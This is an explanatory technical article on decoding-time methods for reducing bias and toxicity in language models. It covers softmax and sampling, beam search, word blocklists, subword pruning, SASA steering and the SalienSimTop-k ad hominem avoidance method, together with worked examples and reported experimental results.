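# Decoding-time bias mitigation in large language models: constrained next-token search and its limits

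## How a model chooses its next word and where a constraint can act

Constrained next-token search is a family of methods for reducing biased or offensive language in the output of a large language model. The model writes by scoring every possible next word, choosing one, and repeating this with the longer text. The scores come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, and can reflect stereotypes in the training text. Constrained next-token search adds requirements to the choice of words without changing the weights. For example, a program might forbid certain words or lower the score of a candidate sentence that resembles a known insult. The category comes from the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024).

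The appeal of constraining the next-word choice is mostly practical. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) points out that retraining a large model for every newly found bias is costly. A change to how the model chooses its next word works with any trained model. But someone has to state the requirement in a form that a program can check, and a lot of what people mean by bias is hard to state that way.

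### From scores to a word

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score s, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one. No token gets a probability of exactly zero, so any slur in the vocabulary remains possible at every step unless something removes it.

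Take a model that has just read "The nurse said that" and, to keep the arithmetic short, has only four tokens to choose from. It gives "she" a logit of 1.79, "he" 0.69, and "they" and "the" 0 each. The exponentials are 6, 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. (These are illustrative numbers, not measurements from a real model.)

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a three-to-one lean toward "she" over "he" in the model becomes "she" in every output. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "he" appears in about one run out of five. But a real vocabulary contains thousands of unsuitable tokens, each with a small probability, and plain sampling eventually draws one of them. Top-k sampling reduces this risk by drawing only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling,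 which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. That set can shrink to one token or grow to about a thousand, depending on how concentrated the probabilities are. Decoders can also divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

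| Decoding rule | she | he | they | the |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The share of "she" ranges from 42 to 100 percent with no change to the model and no constraint on gender. Sheng and colleagues found that real bias scores also vary with the decoder. Any claim that a constraint reduced bias therefore needs a baseline with the same decoding settings.

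### Beam search and the n-best list

Choosing one token at a time can miss the best text overall. The probability of a whole text y of n tokens, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x)

Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step. This may not produce the most probable text, because a less probable first word can lead to a much more probable second one. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the k highest-scoring partial texts at each step and extending all of them.

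With a beam of two, the search in the nurse example keeps "she" (0.60) and "he" (0.20) after the first step. Suppose the model then gives "was", "had" and "would" probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 after "she", and 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 after "he". Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives "she was" 0.27, "she had" 0.21, "he was" 0.14 and "she would" 0.12, while "he had" and "he would" score 0.04 and 0.02. The beam keeps "she was" and "she had", so no sentence with "he" remains after the second step.

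When the candidates are complete, the search returns them as an n-best list, ordered by score. The top candidates are often small variations on one text, as in the example. This matters for bias because a method that picks the fairest candidate can't pick a "he" sentence if the search has already discarded them all.

Beam search also suits some tasks much better than others. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared decoders across five tasks and report that high-probability text is good in machine translation but tends to be repetitive and incoherent in story generation. Even in translation, the single most probable output is often the empty string. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, explain how the most probable output can be atypical, using the example of a coin that lands heads 51 percent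 of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, even though a typical sequence contains many tails. A constraint that relies on beam search is therefore best suited to tasks where the input largely determines the output, and results from translation may not carry over to open-ended chat.

### Social bias and toxicity

Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes among social groups that result from historical and structural differences in power. They divide it into representational harms, such as stereotypes, slurs and poor performance on a group's dialect, and allocational harms, such as a résumé screener that repeats past hiring inequities. Most experiments measure toxicity as rude, hateful or abusive language, whoever the target is.

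Slurs are both toxic and biased, which is probably why people treat toxicity and bias as the same thing. But a sentence can be biased without containing a rude word, as in "Women are so patient and gentle that nursing suits them far better than surgery." A filter on bad words would let that stereotype through and block "Damn, I left my umbrella on the bus," which harms nobody. The literature also uses the terms inconsistently. The survey's table lists toxicity as a type of social bias and limits it to language that attacks a social group, which is narrower than the usual classifier definition.

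Even in the nurse example, the right probabilities depend on which fairness criterion is used. One of the survey's criteria, equal neutral associations, requires words for different groups to be equally likely in a neutral context, so "she" and "he" would get 0.40 each. Another, replicated distributions, requires the links between groups and neutral words in the output to match those in some reference data. If most nurses in that data are women, "she" could be much more likely than "he". A decoder can enforce either criterion, but it can't determine which one is appropriate.

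The survey also distinguishes local bias from global bias. Local bias appears in the next-token probabilities, for example when "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for" have different likely continuations. Global bias is a property of a whole stretch of text, such as a consistently colder tone about one group, and a program may not be able to detect it at any single token.

### What the experiments measure

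The standard toxicity classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text between 0 and 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that other people would probably quit the conversation. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service and concluded that it was never fit for the central role it came to play. It scores each text without its context and systematically misses implicit hate speech. In Jigsaw's own early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 17,280 people and found that only half agreed with Perspective API on comments it had rated 90 percent likely to be toxic.

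A less visible problem is that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them with toxic text. About 10,000 openings had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. Hartmann and colleagues put the net drop in the number labelled toxic at 49 percent. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore not comparable, and a before-and-after comparison within one paper is much more informative than one across papers. Researchers can rerun the old scores only until December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

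**Perplexity.** Researchers use perplexity as a rough check on fluency. It is the inverse of the text's probability, averaged per token:

perplexity(y) = p(y | x)^(−1/n)

High perplexity means that the scoring model assigns the text a low probability. In the nurse example, "she was" has a perplexity of 1.9 and "he was" 2.7, although both are good English. A constraint that pushes against a stereotype should therefore raise perplexity somewhat, and the rise alone doesn't show that the writing got worse. Sheng and colleagues also warn that a scoring model with little African American English in its training data will rate that dialect unfairly. Very low perplexity isn't a good sign either, since Holtzman and colleagues found that text from likelihood-maximising decoders was more predictable than human writing.

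**BLEU** is the traditional score for translation quality. It runs from 0 to 1 (many papers print it as 0 to 100) and reflects how many of the short word sequences in a translation also occur in a human reference translation. One wrong gender ending changes only a few of those sequences, so a system can have a good BLEU score and still get people's gender wrong throughout.

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that tests whether translation systems get a person's gender right. One example is "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." In English, only the pronoun shows the doctor's gender, but a Spanish translation must use either "la doctora" or "el doctor". The evaluation translates each sentence, aligns the English word for the person with its translation, and identifies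 the grammatical gender with a language-specific analyser. Accuracy is the share of sentences with the correct gender. ΔG is the difference in performance between masculine and feminine referents, and ΔS is the difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. Both should be near zero. Human annotators agreed with the automatic procedure 87 percent of the time and with each other 90 percent of the time, so the automation adds little noise.

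The four commercial systems in the 2019 test scored between 28.9 percent (SYSTRAN into Ukrainian) and 74.1 percent (Microsoft into German), and all of them did better when the role fitted the stereotype. WinoMT has no reference translations, so researchers have to measure BLEU on another data set, as Saunders and Byrne note in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020). The WinoMT and BLEU scores in a typical results table therefore come from different sentences.

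Gender accuracy is a flawed measure because a system can get a sentence right by following the stereotype and ignoring the pronoun. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct only if the system also gets the same sentence right with "he" and "she" swapped. On English to Italian, the translation model TowerInstruct had an ordinary accuracy of 58.6 percent (72.9 for masculine referents, 52.0 for feminine ones), but only 36.7 percent on the stricter measure. TowerInstruct is a small model built on Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so I would not read those figures as the current state of the art.

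The error still occurs, though. In September 2025, ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" even though the English sentence called the housekeeper "he". *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque and also found that current systems default to masculine forms, even for occupations clearly associated with women.

### Where a constraint can act

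A constraint can act on the set of allowed tokens, on the score of a partial text, or on the choice among finished texts.

A constraint on the allowed tokens sets some probabilities to zero before the decoder chooses a token, then rescales the rest. If a program bans "she" in the nurse example, "he" rises to 0.50 and "they" and "the" to 0.25 each. This takes little compute and works with any decoder. Because the model generates from left to right, the program has to decide which tokens to ban before the rest of the sentence exists.

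A constraint that acts on the score of a partial text changes which candidates stay in the beam. Suppose the search halves the score of every text that begins with "she". Then "she was" falls from 0.27 to 0.135 and "she had" from 0.21 to 0.105, while "he was" stays at 0.14. The beam of two now keeps "he was" and "she was", so both genders remain available for the next step.

Reranking applies a constraint to finished texts. The decoder produces several complete candidates, and an added criterion is used to select one. Because the criterion can cover tone or meaning across the whole text, reranking is well suited to dealing with global bias, but it is limited to the candidates the search has produced.

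Constraints also differ in strictness. A hard constraint removes every candidate that breaks it, like the ban on "she". A soft constraint lowers the score of an offending candidate, which can still win if its probability is high enough. Welleck and colleagues give a general form that covers both:

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × c(y)

Here q is the constrained decoder's target distribution, and c(y) expresses the requirement. For a hard constraint, c(y) is 1 if the text complies and 0 if it doesn't. For a soft constraint, it is a positive weight, smaller for worse texts. A hard constraint guarantees only that the text meets the literal condition someone wrote down. If that condition is a list of banned words, the text won't contain those words, but it can still express the stereotype about nurses and surgeons.

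In practice, access to the model limits which of these methods a developer can use. Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial interfaces increasingly withheld next-token probabilities and that OpenAI's did not support beam search. Many interfaces still let users ban tokens or adjust their logits. An outside developer could therefore block words or rerank several finished answers, but applying penalties during beam search generally required a model whose probabilities the developer could see.

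### Neighbouring methods and blurred boundaries

Retraining differs from constrained search in that it changes the weights. Rewriting edits a text after the model has finished it, for example by replacing "he" with "they". A further group of methods reshapes the whole next-token distribution, usually with help from another model:

- PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) steers generation with the gradients of a small classifier.
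- GeDi compares next-token probabilities under a desired and an undesired attribute, such as non-toxic and toxic, and shifts the main model's choice accordingly.
- DExperts raises tokens that a model of non-toxic text favours and lowers those that a model of toxic text favours.
- Self-Debias needs no second model, and instead compares the model's ordinary predictions with its predictions after a description of the unwanted behaviour.

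These groups overlap. Gallegos and colleagues discuss PPLM together with constrained search because it can rerank outputs by toxicity score, and they cite the same 2020 work by Gehman and colleagues for both blocking words and reshaping probabilities. Their category also includes reranking complete chatbot replies, which is not really a search over next tokens. Other surveys classify the methods differently. Welleck and colleagues reserve "constrained decoding" for methods that strictly enforce a condition, which would exclude every soft penalty. Gallegos and colleagues treat NeuroLogic, a decoder that checks logical rules during beam search, as a soft penalty, but *A Survey on LLM Inference-Time Self-Improvement* (Dong, Teleki and Caverlee, 2024) lists its direct successor under hard constraints.

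## Blocking offensive words and avoiding known hostile phrases

The simplest constraint on decoding is a list of forbidden words. If B is the set of blocked tokens and p(v) is the model's probability for token v, banning B and rescaling the rest gives every other token the probability

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u), summing over every token u outside B

Programs usually get this result by setting the logits of blocked tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, since exp(−∞) is zero.

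Blocking "she" in the nurse example removes 0.60 of the probability, so "he", "they" and "the" each become 2.5 times as likely (1/0.40), with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The model can still write "The nurse said that the job suited her," which expresses the stereotype with "her", a word that isn't on the list.

Because blocking rescales the remaining probabilities, a blocklist's effect depends on how much probability the model gives to the listed words, which varies a lot between the experiments below. If a slur has a probability of 0.001, blocking it multiplies every other token's probability by about 1.001, and most texts come out unchanged. If a swear word has a probability of 0.60, blocking it usually changes the next word and makes every remaining token 2.5 times as likely, including any insults missing from the list.

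### From listed words to blocked tokens

Blocklists are written as words, but a decoder blocks tokens, which may be only parts of words. Suppose a tokeniser splits "moron" into "mor" and "on", "baron" into "bar" and "on", and "mortar" into "mor" and "tar". Blocking both pieces of "moron" everywhere would also rule out "baron" and "mortar". Blocking only "mor" would spare "baron" but still rule out "mortar".

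A more precise rule blocks "on" only directly after "mor". *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which is about making models forget particular targets, uses a stricter version that always blocks the first token of a forbidden string and blocks a later token only when the string's earlier tokens have already appeared.

Waiting until the last piece to block a word means the decoder has already written "mor" and has to finish the word somehow. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how badly this can go. They repeatedly blocked a model's two most probable tokens, whatever those tokens were, and measured whether it could still solve grade-school maths problems. Google's Gemma-3-12B-it solved 81 percent of 100 problems when they blocked tokens only at the start of words, but 1 percent when they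 blocked them only in the middle. The other three model families they tested also fell to between 1 and 5 percent with mid-word blocking.

A list of offensive words would interfere far less often than that, so it is unlikely to cause a similar collapse. Still, the contrast suggests that blocking works better at the start of a word, where the model can switch to a synonym. The trade-off is that an early block also rules out harmless words that start the same way, while a late one can leave the decoder partway through a word it can't finish. Beam search should ease the problem, since other candidates in the beam may never have started the forbidden word.

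Offensive words are also hard to block because the same word can be represented by different tokens. The tokens can change when the word is capitalized, made plural or preceded by a space, and a model can also spell the word out from smaller pieces. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which the prompt describes a football chant and stops after the letter F. The model finishes the swear word even with the paper's detoxification method at its strongest setting. A filter that looks for whole words in the model's output would miss it because the first letter is in the prompt.

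A careful programmer can solve most of these engineering problems, but context is harder to handle. A dog breeder and a bully can use the same word for different purposes, and a blocklist blocks it in both cases. It can also block words that members of a minority use about themselves. And a sentence can be hostile without containing any word that belongs on a blocklist.

### How much blocking reduces toxicity

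In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman et al. (2020) tested a word filter on the small version of GPT-2. The filter gave zero probability to every word on a public list of profanity and slurs, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective API.

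The paper reports expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest toxicity score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more. On the roughly 22,000 toxic prompts, the filter lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.75 to 0.68 and toxicity probability from 0.88 to 0.81. On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.51 to 0.48 and toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.43.

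The second measure slightly understates the filter's effect, because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count against it. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk and the samples were independent, a toxicity probability of 0.88 would mean that 8.1 percent of single continuations were toxic, and 0.81 would mean 6.4 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. That is worthwhile for a method that needs almost no extra computation, but most of the toxicity remained. Further training on non-toxic text lowered the toxicity probability on the toxic prompts much more, to 0.59.

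PPLM, the gradient-based method from the previous section, scored lower still, at 0.49. However, Gehman and colleagues sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for it, because each one took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, and fewer samples give fewer chances of a toxic one. By the same arithmetic, untreated GPT-2 would fall from 0.88 to about 0.57 with 10 samples, so part of PPLM's lead probably comes from the smaller sample.

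Results for chatbots were similar. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, added a blocklist to BlenderBot, a 2.7-billion-parameter Facebook chatbot that used beam search with a beam size of 10. They used n-gram blocking (an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens), in which the search drops any partial reply that completes a listed word or phrase and continues with the others. They tested two lists, the default one in Facebook's dialogue software and a longer-established one from Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), on 2,000 Reddit conversations and 2,000 politer ones written by crowdworkers.

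On the Reddit conversations, blocking necessarily cut the share of replies with a listed word from 1.7 percent to zero. But the share that a trained safety classifier flagged as offensive fell only from 10.0 percent to 9.1 percent with the default list and 7.9 percent with the CMU list, or 18 and 42 fewer replies out of 2,000. On the crowdworkers' conversations, the classifier flagged 1.8 percent of replies before blocking and 1.8 or 1.7 percent after, depending on the list. The replies overlapped with human ones about as much as before (an F1 score of 0.181 instead of 0.182), so blocking did little harm by that measure.

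These figures suggest a limit on what a blocklist can do. Only 1.7 percent of BlenderBot's replies contained a listed word, while the classifier flagged 10.0 percent as offensive. Even if all of the replies with a listed word had been offensive and blocking had made them harmless, about 8.3 percent would still have been offensive. The default list achieved roughly half of that possible 1.7-point reduction, presumably because some replies stayed offensive after the search had swapped in another word. (The CMU list got slightly below 8.3 percent, perhaps because it contains other words.) Xu and colleagues also blocked a list of gendered words, which has no direct connection to offensiveness, and the flagged share fell to 9.4 percent, which is hard to distinguish from the default list's 9.1 percent.

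Xu and colleagues concluded that the chatbot could still be offensive using individually acceptable words, and they did not pursue blocking further. In one exchange that illustrates the problem, a user called old people gross, and BlenderBot, running without a blocklist, agreed and then changed the subject to walking its dogs. A sensible blocklist would not contain "old", "people" or "gross".

### A larger effect on Llama-2

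Ko and colleagues got a far larger reduction from almost the same list. Their main subject is SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), a method that steers the model using its own internal representations. It starts from about two million online comments that people have rated for toxicity. The model turns each comment into a vector, and SASA fits a boundary between the vectors of toxic and non-toxic comments. During decoding, it works out on which side of the boundary the text would fall after each candidate token, and how far from it. Call this distance the margin. SASA then adjusts the probabilities:

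p = softmax(logits + β × softmax(margins))

A larger β pushes harder towards non-toxic text.

Ko and colleagues combined SASA with a filter on 403 words from the public list that Gehman and colleagues had used. They tested the combination on Llama-2-7b without safety training, using the "challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, on which each of several untreated models had produced highly toxic text. The toxic rate is the same measure as Gehman's toxicity probability, again over 25 continuations.

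| Steering strength β | Toxic rate, SASA alone | Toxic rate, SASA and filter | Perplexity, SASA alone | Perplexity, SASA and filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.942 | 0.495 | 5.72 | 14.15 |
| 50 | 0.686 | 0.178 | 6.75 | 18.02 |
| 100 | 0.569 | 0.121 | 7.03 | 18.84 |
| 500 | 0.447 | 0.080 | 7.20 | 19.66 |

The first row comes closest to testing the filter alone, because SASA with β at 10 hardly changed the model, lowering its toxic rate only from 0.974 to 0.942. Adding the filter cut the rate to 0.495. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from 10.8 percent to 2.7 percent, a reduction of three quarters, compared with a fifth on GPT-2.

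The prompts are probably the main reason for the difference. Gehman and colleagues used every prompt in the collection that scored 0.5 or more, whereas the challenging prompts are the ones most likely to provoke toxic text. Many of them are full of swearing, and others stop just before an expected swear word, such as one ending in "full of". Untreated Llama-2 scored 0.929 for profanity on these prompts, but only 0.249 for identity attacks and 0.308 for threats. The model was therefore giving a lot of probability to words on the list, which is when blocking has the most effect. By contrast, few of BlenderBot's offensive replies contained listed words.

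SASA's steering may also have made the filter more effective. Blocking a swear word raises the probability of every other token in proportion, including insults that aren't on the list, and the steering then lowers the probability of some of those insults. Since β was only 10 in the first row, this can't explain much of that result, but it could matter more in later rows. The effects of other differences are harder to judge. Llama-2 is larger than GPT-2 and its tokeniser splits words differently, so the same list can block different things. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective API between the two experiments, so the absolute scores aren't comparable, as the previous section explained.

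Part of the rise in perplexity from 5.72 to 14.15 is what a successful block should produce, as with "he was" in the nurse example. Ko and colleagues measured perplexity by giving a larger model, Llama-2-70b, both the prompt and the continuation. After a prompt full of swearing, another swear word is likely, so using a different word raises perplexity. The rise could also include damage to the rest of the sentence, as Ko and colleagues suspected, but perplexity can't separate the two.

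SASA alone with β at 500 did better than the word filter with β at 10, with a lower toxic rate (0.447 versus 0.495) and about half the perplexity. A developer who can read the model's internal representations should probably try stronger steering first, and add a word filter only if certain words must never appear. Stronger steering isn't an option for a developer who can only adjust logits through an interface.

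### Protecting innocent words with a whitelist

Some methods block every piece of every listed word, which makes overblocking much worse. Lu and Lam (2024) proposed one such method, ToxPrune, in *Toxic Subword Pruning for Dialogue Response Generation on Large Language Models*. It is meant for models that already produce toxic text, for example because an attacker has retrained them. The Llama-3.1 tokeniser split their list of 254 offensive words into 404 pieces, and they stopped the decoder from choosing any of those pieces. They also suggest deleting the pieces from the model's files so that no prompt can bring them back, which would change the model itself and not only decoding.

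The proposed remedy for overblocking is a whitelist of protected words. Before blocking anything, the program removes from the blocklist any offensive word that shares a piece with a protected word. With the earlier splits, protecting "baron" means no longer blocking "moron", because both contain the piece "on".

The whitelist reduces overblocking by allowing some offensive words again. It protects only the words someone thought to include, and it cannot allow a word in one context and block it in another. Blocking "on" only after "mor" would avoid this particular conflict without giving up either word. That rule needs a record of the last few tokens, which every decoder already has, so the whitelist seems most useful to someone who wants to delete the pieces permanently.

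In their main experiments, Lu and Lam varied how much of the blocklist they applied, so the results show the effect of blocking rather than of the whitelist. They used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people who play assigned characters. One model was NSFW-3B, which its developers had trained to use dirty words. Before any blocking, GPT-4 rated the toxicity of its replies at 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a quarter of the pieces on the blocklist reduced this to 0.66, half to 0.48, three quarters to 0.24, and all of them to 0.13.

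This fits the pattern from Llama-2, since almost everything wrong with NSFW-3B's replies was in the words on the list. The full list covered 72 percent of the toxic words it produced. Other simple remedies failed on this model. Asking it to rephrase its toxic replies barely helped (0.87), and generating a new reply whenever GPT-4 objected usually produced another toxic one, with over 80 percent of cases still unsafe after three attempts. But GPT-4 was instructed to count dirty words as toxic even when nobody meant any harm by them, so a method that removes dirty words is bound to do well on this test.

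The other model was the base version of Llama-3.1. GPT-4 had already rated the toxicity of its replies at 0.00, so the block couldn't lower it. With the full blocklist, BLEU fell from 53.7 to 49.7 on the original version of PersonaChat but barely changed on a reworded version (51.6 before, 51.8 after). The vocabulary became more varied on both. BLEU scores around 50 are surprisingly high for open conversation, where a good reply rarely repeats the reference, so the exact size of the loss may be unreliable. Still, the comparison suggests that blocking pieces is a poor precaution for a model that rarely swears.

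### Avoiding text that resembles known attacks

*Nice Try, Kiddo* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) addresses ad hominem replies, which attack the person who wrote a post instead of the position they took. Word lists are badly suited to this kind of hostility. Some of these replies contain plain insults, but others are condescending ("Nice try, kiddo") or pick on a mistake, such as answering a post about Black Lives Matter by correcting its spelling of "you're". Whether a reply is an attack can also depend on the post. For example, calling people who promote veganism arrogant fools is a personal attack if the post promoted veganism, but not if its writer said they don't understand veganism.

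Their method, SalienSimTop-k, compares the text with a collection of phrases instead of searching it for exact matches. The phrases come from replies that people had labelled as ad hominem or not. For each run of three, four or five words u, Sheng and colleagues calculated how typical it is of a class a:

S(u, a) = (count of u in class a + λ) / (count of u in the other class + λ)

They set λ to 0.5, which avoids division by zero, and kept every phrase with a score of at least 5.5. A phrase that occurs five times in ad hominem replies and never in the others scores 5.5/0.5, or 11. With three occurrences instead of five, it would score 7 and still make the list.

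The highest-scoring ad hominem phrases include "you're a troll", "you're being a", "don't know what" and "how can you". The last two are common in hostile replies but also appear in many harmless ones, so blocking them outright would be a mistake. The non-hostile list includes "thank you for" and "you are right".

To compare phrases by meaning, the method uses the model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent tokens so that similar tokens have similar numbers. It averages the embeddings of the tokens in each listed phrase, which gives one vector per phrase. Decoding then works as follows:

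1. The decoder keeps the 40 most probable next tokens, rescales their probabilities, and samples 10 candidates from them.
2. It joins the first candidate to the last four tokens of the text and averages the embeddings of all five.
3. It calculates sim_a, the average cosine similarity between this vector and the vectors of the ad hominem phrases, and sim_b, the same for the non-hostile phrases. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.)
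4. If sim_a − sim_b ≤ γ, it accepts the candidate. Otherwise it tries the next one. Sheng and colleagues set γ to 0, so the text has to be at least as similar to the non-hostile phrases as to the hostile ones.
5. If all 10 candidates fail, it deletes the last token of the text and goes back a step.

Suppose the reply so far is "I think that you are just a" and the first three candidates are "troll", "joke" and "bit". For "troll", the five tokens are "you are just a troll". Say that sim_a is 0.41 and sim_b is 0.36. The difference is 0.05, which is above zero, so the decoder rejects "troll". For "joke", it gets 0.39 and 0.37 and rejects that as well. For "bit", it gets 0.35 and 0.38. The difference is −0.03, so the decoder accepts "bit" and the reply might go on "you are just a bit early". Had all 10 candidates failed, it would have deleted "a" and sampled 10 new tokens to follow "you are just".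 (The similarities are made up for the example.)

The decoder accepts the first five tokens of a reply without testing them, because there aren't yet enough tokens to compare. It can go back at most five times in one reply, and after that it accepts whatever it samples. This limit keeps the method from getting stuck, but it can let a hostile reply through.

Sheng and colleagues call this a soft constraint. It differs slightly from a score penalty because each candidate either passes or fails, and a high probability can't outweigh a failure. The constraint is soft because of the similarity measure and the limit on backtracking. No phrase is strictly forbidden, and one of the failures they print contains "you're a troll" word for word. Because the method averages over the whole list, an exact match with one phrase has little effect. Averaging also discards word order, so the method can't distinguish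 "you are not a troll" from "are you not a troll".

### Results on personal attacks

The experiment used the medium, 355-million-parameter version of DialoGPT, a chatbot built on GPT-2 that Microsoft had trained on Reddit conversations. Between August and October 2020, Sheng and colleagues collected 14,585 English posts and replies from Twitter about Black Lives Matter, MeToo, veganism and working from home. They generated a new reply to every post with each method and used a classifier to detect ad hominems. Annotators also labelled 100 replies per method and topic, and rated a smaller sample from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the post.

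Sheng and colleagues compared SalienSimTop-k with ordinary DialoGPT and three other methods. The first began each post with a nonsense phrase that an automatic search had found to make ad hominems less likely. The second was PPLM with a classifier trained for this purpose. The third was DialoGPT after further training on the replies about working from home, which contained few attacks. They also tested this retrained model in combination with SalienSimTop-k.

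| Method | Black Lives Matter | MeToo | Veganism | Working from home | Attacks in 400 replies (annotators) | Coherence | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DialoGPT | 21.7% | 18.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 31 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Nonsense phrase | 12.6% | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 22 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| PPLM | 11.1% | 8.0% | 5.1% | 3.0% | 8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrained model | 11.0% | 8.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 24 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
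| SalienSimTop-k | 6.7% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Retrained model with SalienSimTop-k | 3.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 12 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

The percentages come from the classifier's labels, by which SalienSimTop-k removed about 70 percent of the attacks and beat every other single method. The annotators' labels also show a reduction, but they don't support that ranking. The annotators found 9 attacks in 400 replies with SalienSimTop-k and 8 with PPLM, and they found slightly more attacks when Sheng and colleagues added the retrained model. These counts are small, but the classifier was trained on the same labelled replies that produced the phrase list, so it may overstate the benefit of avoiding those phrases.

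The stronger argument for SalienSimTop-k over PPLM is reply quality, since annotators rated its replies 4.4 for coherence and PPLM's 3.8. The relevance score of 3.3 in the table is a correction. The published table gives an average of 4.1, which would be well above every other method's, but the scores for the four topics are 3.2, 3.2, 3.6 and 3.1, which average 3.3. The 4.1 is most likely a misprint. The corrected score is slightly higher than ordinary DialoGPT's and lower than the retrained model's. Each average is based on 100 replies, with three annotators per reply, so a gap of 0.2 is small.

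The method is also fast, producing a reply in less than a second. Sheng and colleagues counted how often the decoder tried another candidate token or went back, rather than accepting a token and moving on. These non-forward operations made up 13 percent of all operations, and 10 percent with the retrained model. The shares are low because most of the text in most replies isn't hostile, so the first candidate usually passes.

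### Why personal attacks bear on bias

An ad hominem isn't a social bias in itself, since anyone can be the target, but Sheng and colleagues give two reasons for treating it as part of the bias problem. Stereotypes already make some people seem less credible, and a personal attack can damage their credibility further even when it is obviously irrelevant. People whom a chatbot abuses may also stop using it, so a group that it abuses more loses more of the benefit.

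They chose the four topics to test whether that happens. Veganism is controversial but doesn't directly concern a marginalised group, so it helps separate hostility about controversial subjects from hostility about race and sexual violence. Twitter users attacked the person they were replying to in 20.8 percent of replies about Black Lives Matter and 19.1 percent about MeToo, against 4.7 percent for veganism and 1.9 percent for working from home. DialoGPT's rates followed the same order, but it was much more hostile than people about veganism. With only one controversial topic for comparison, it is hard to be sure how much of the gap comes from the groups involved.

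A hashtag also identifies a post's subject, not which side its author is on. One post in the collection calls Black Lives Matter a terrorist group. A personal attack on its author is still an ad hominem, but it isn't an attack on a Black person or a supporter of the movement. The higher rate shows that conversations about these subjects are more hostile, but the researchers would have had to know who wrote the posts to show that members of the groups themselves receive more attacks.

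SalienSimTop-k reduced attacks by a similar proportion on every topic, between 69 and 76 percent. The gap in attack rates between posts about Black Lives Matter and posts about working from home shrank from 14.6 percentage points to 4.7. The relative gap did not shrink, and DialoGPT's replies still attacked the author a little over three times as often when the post was about Black Lives Matter.

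## Searching for differently gendered versions of a translation

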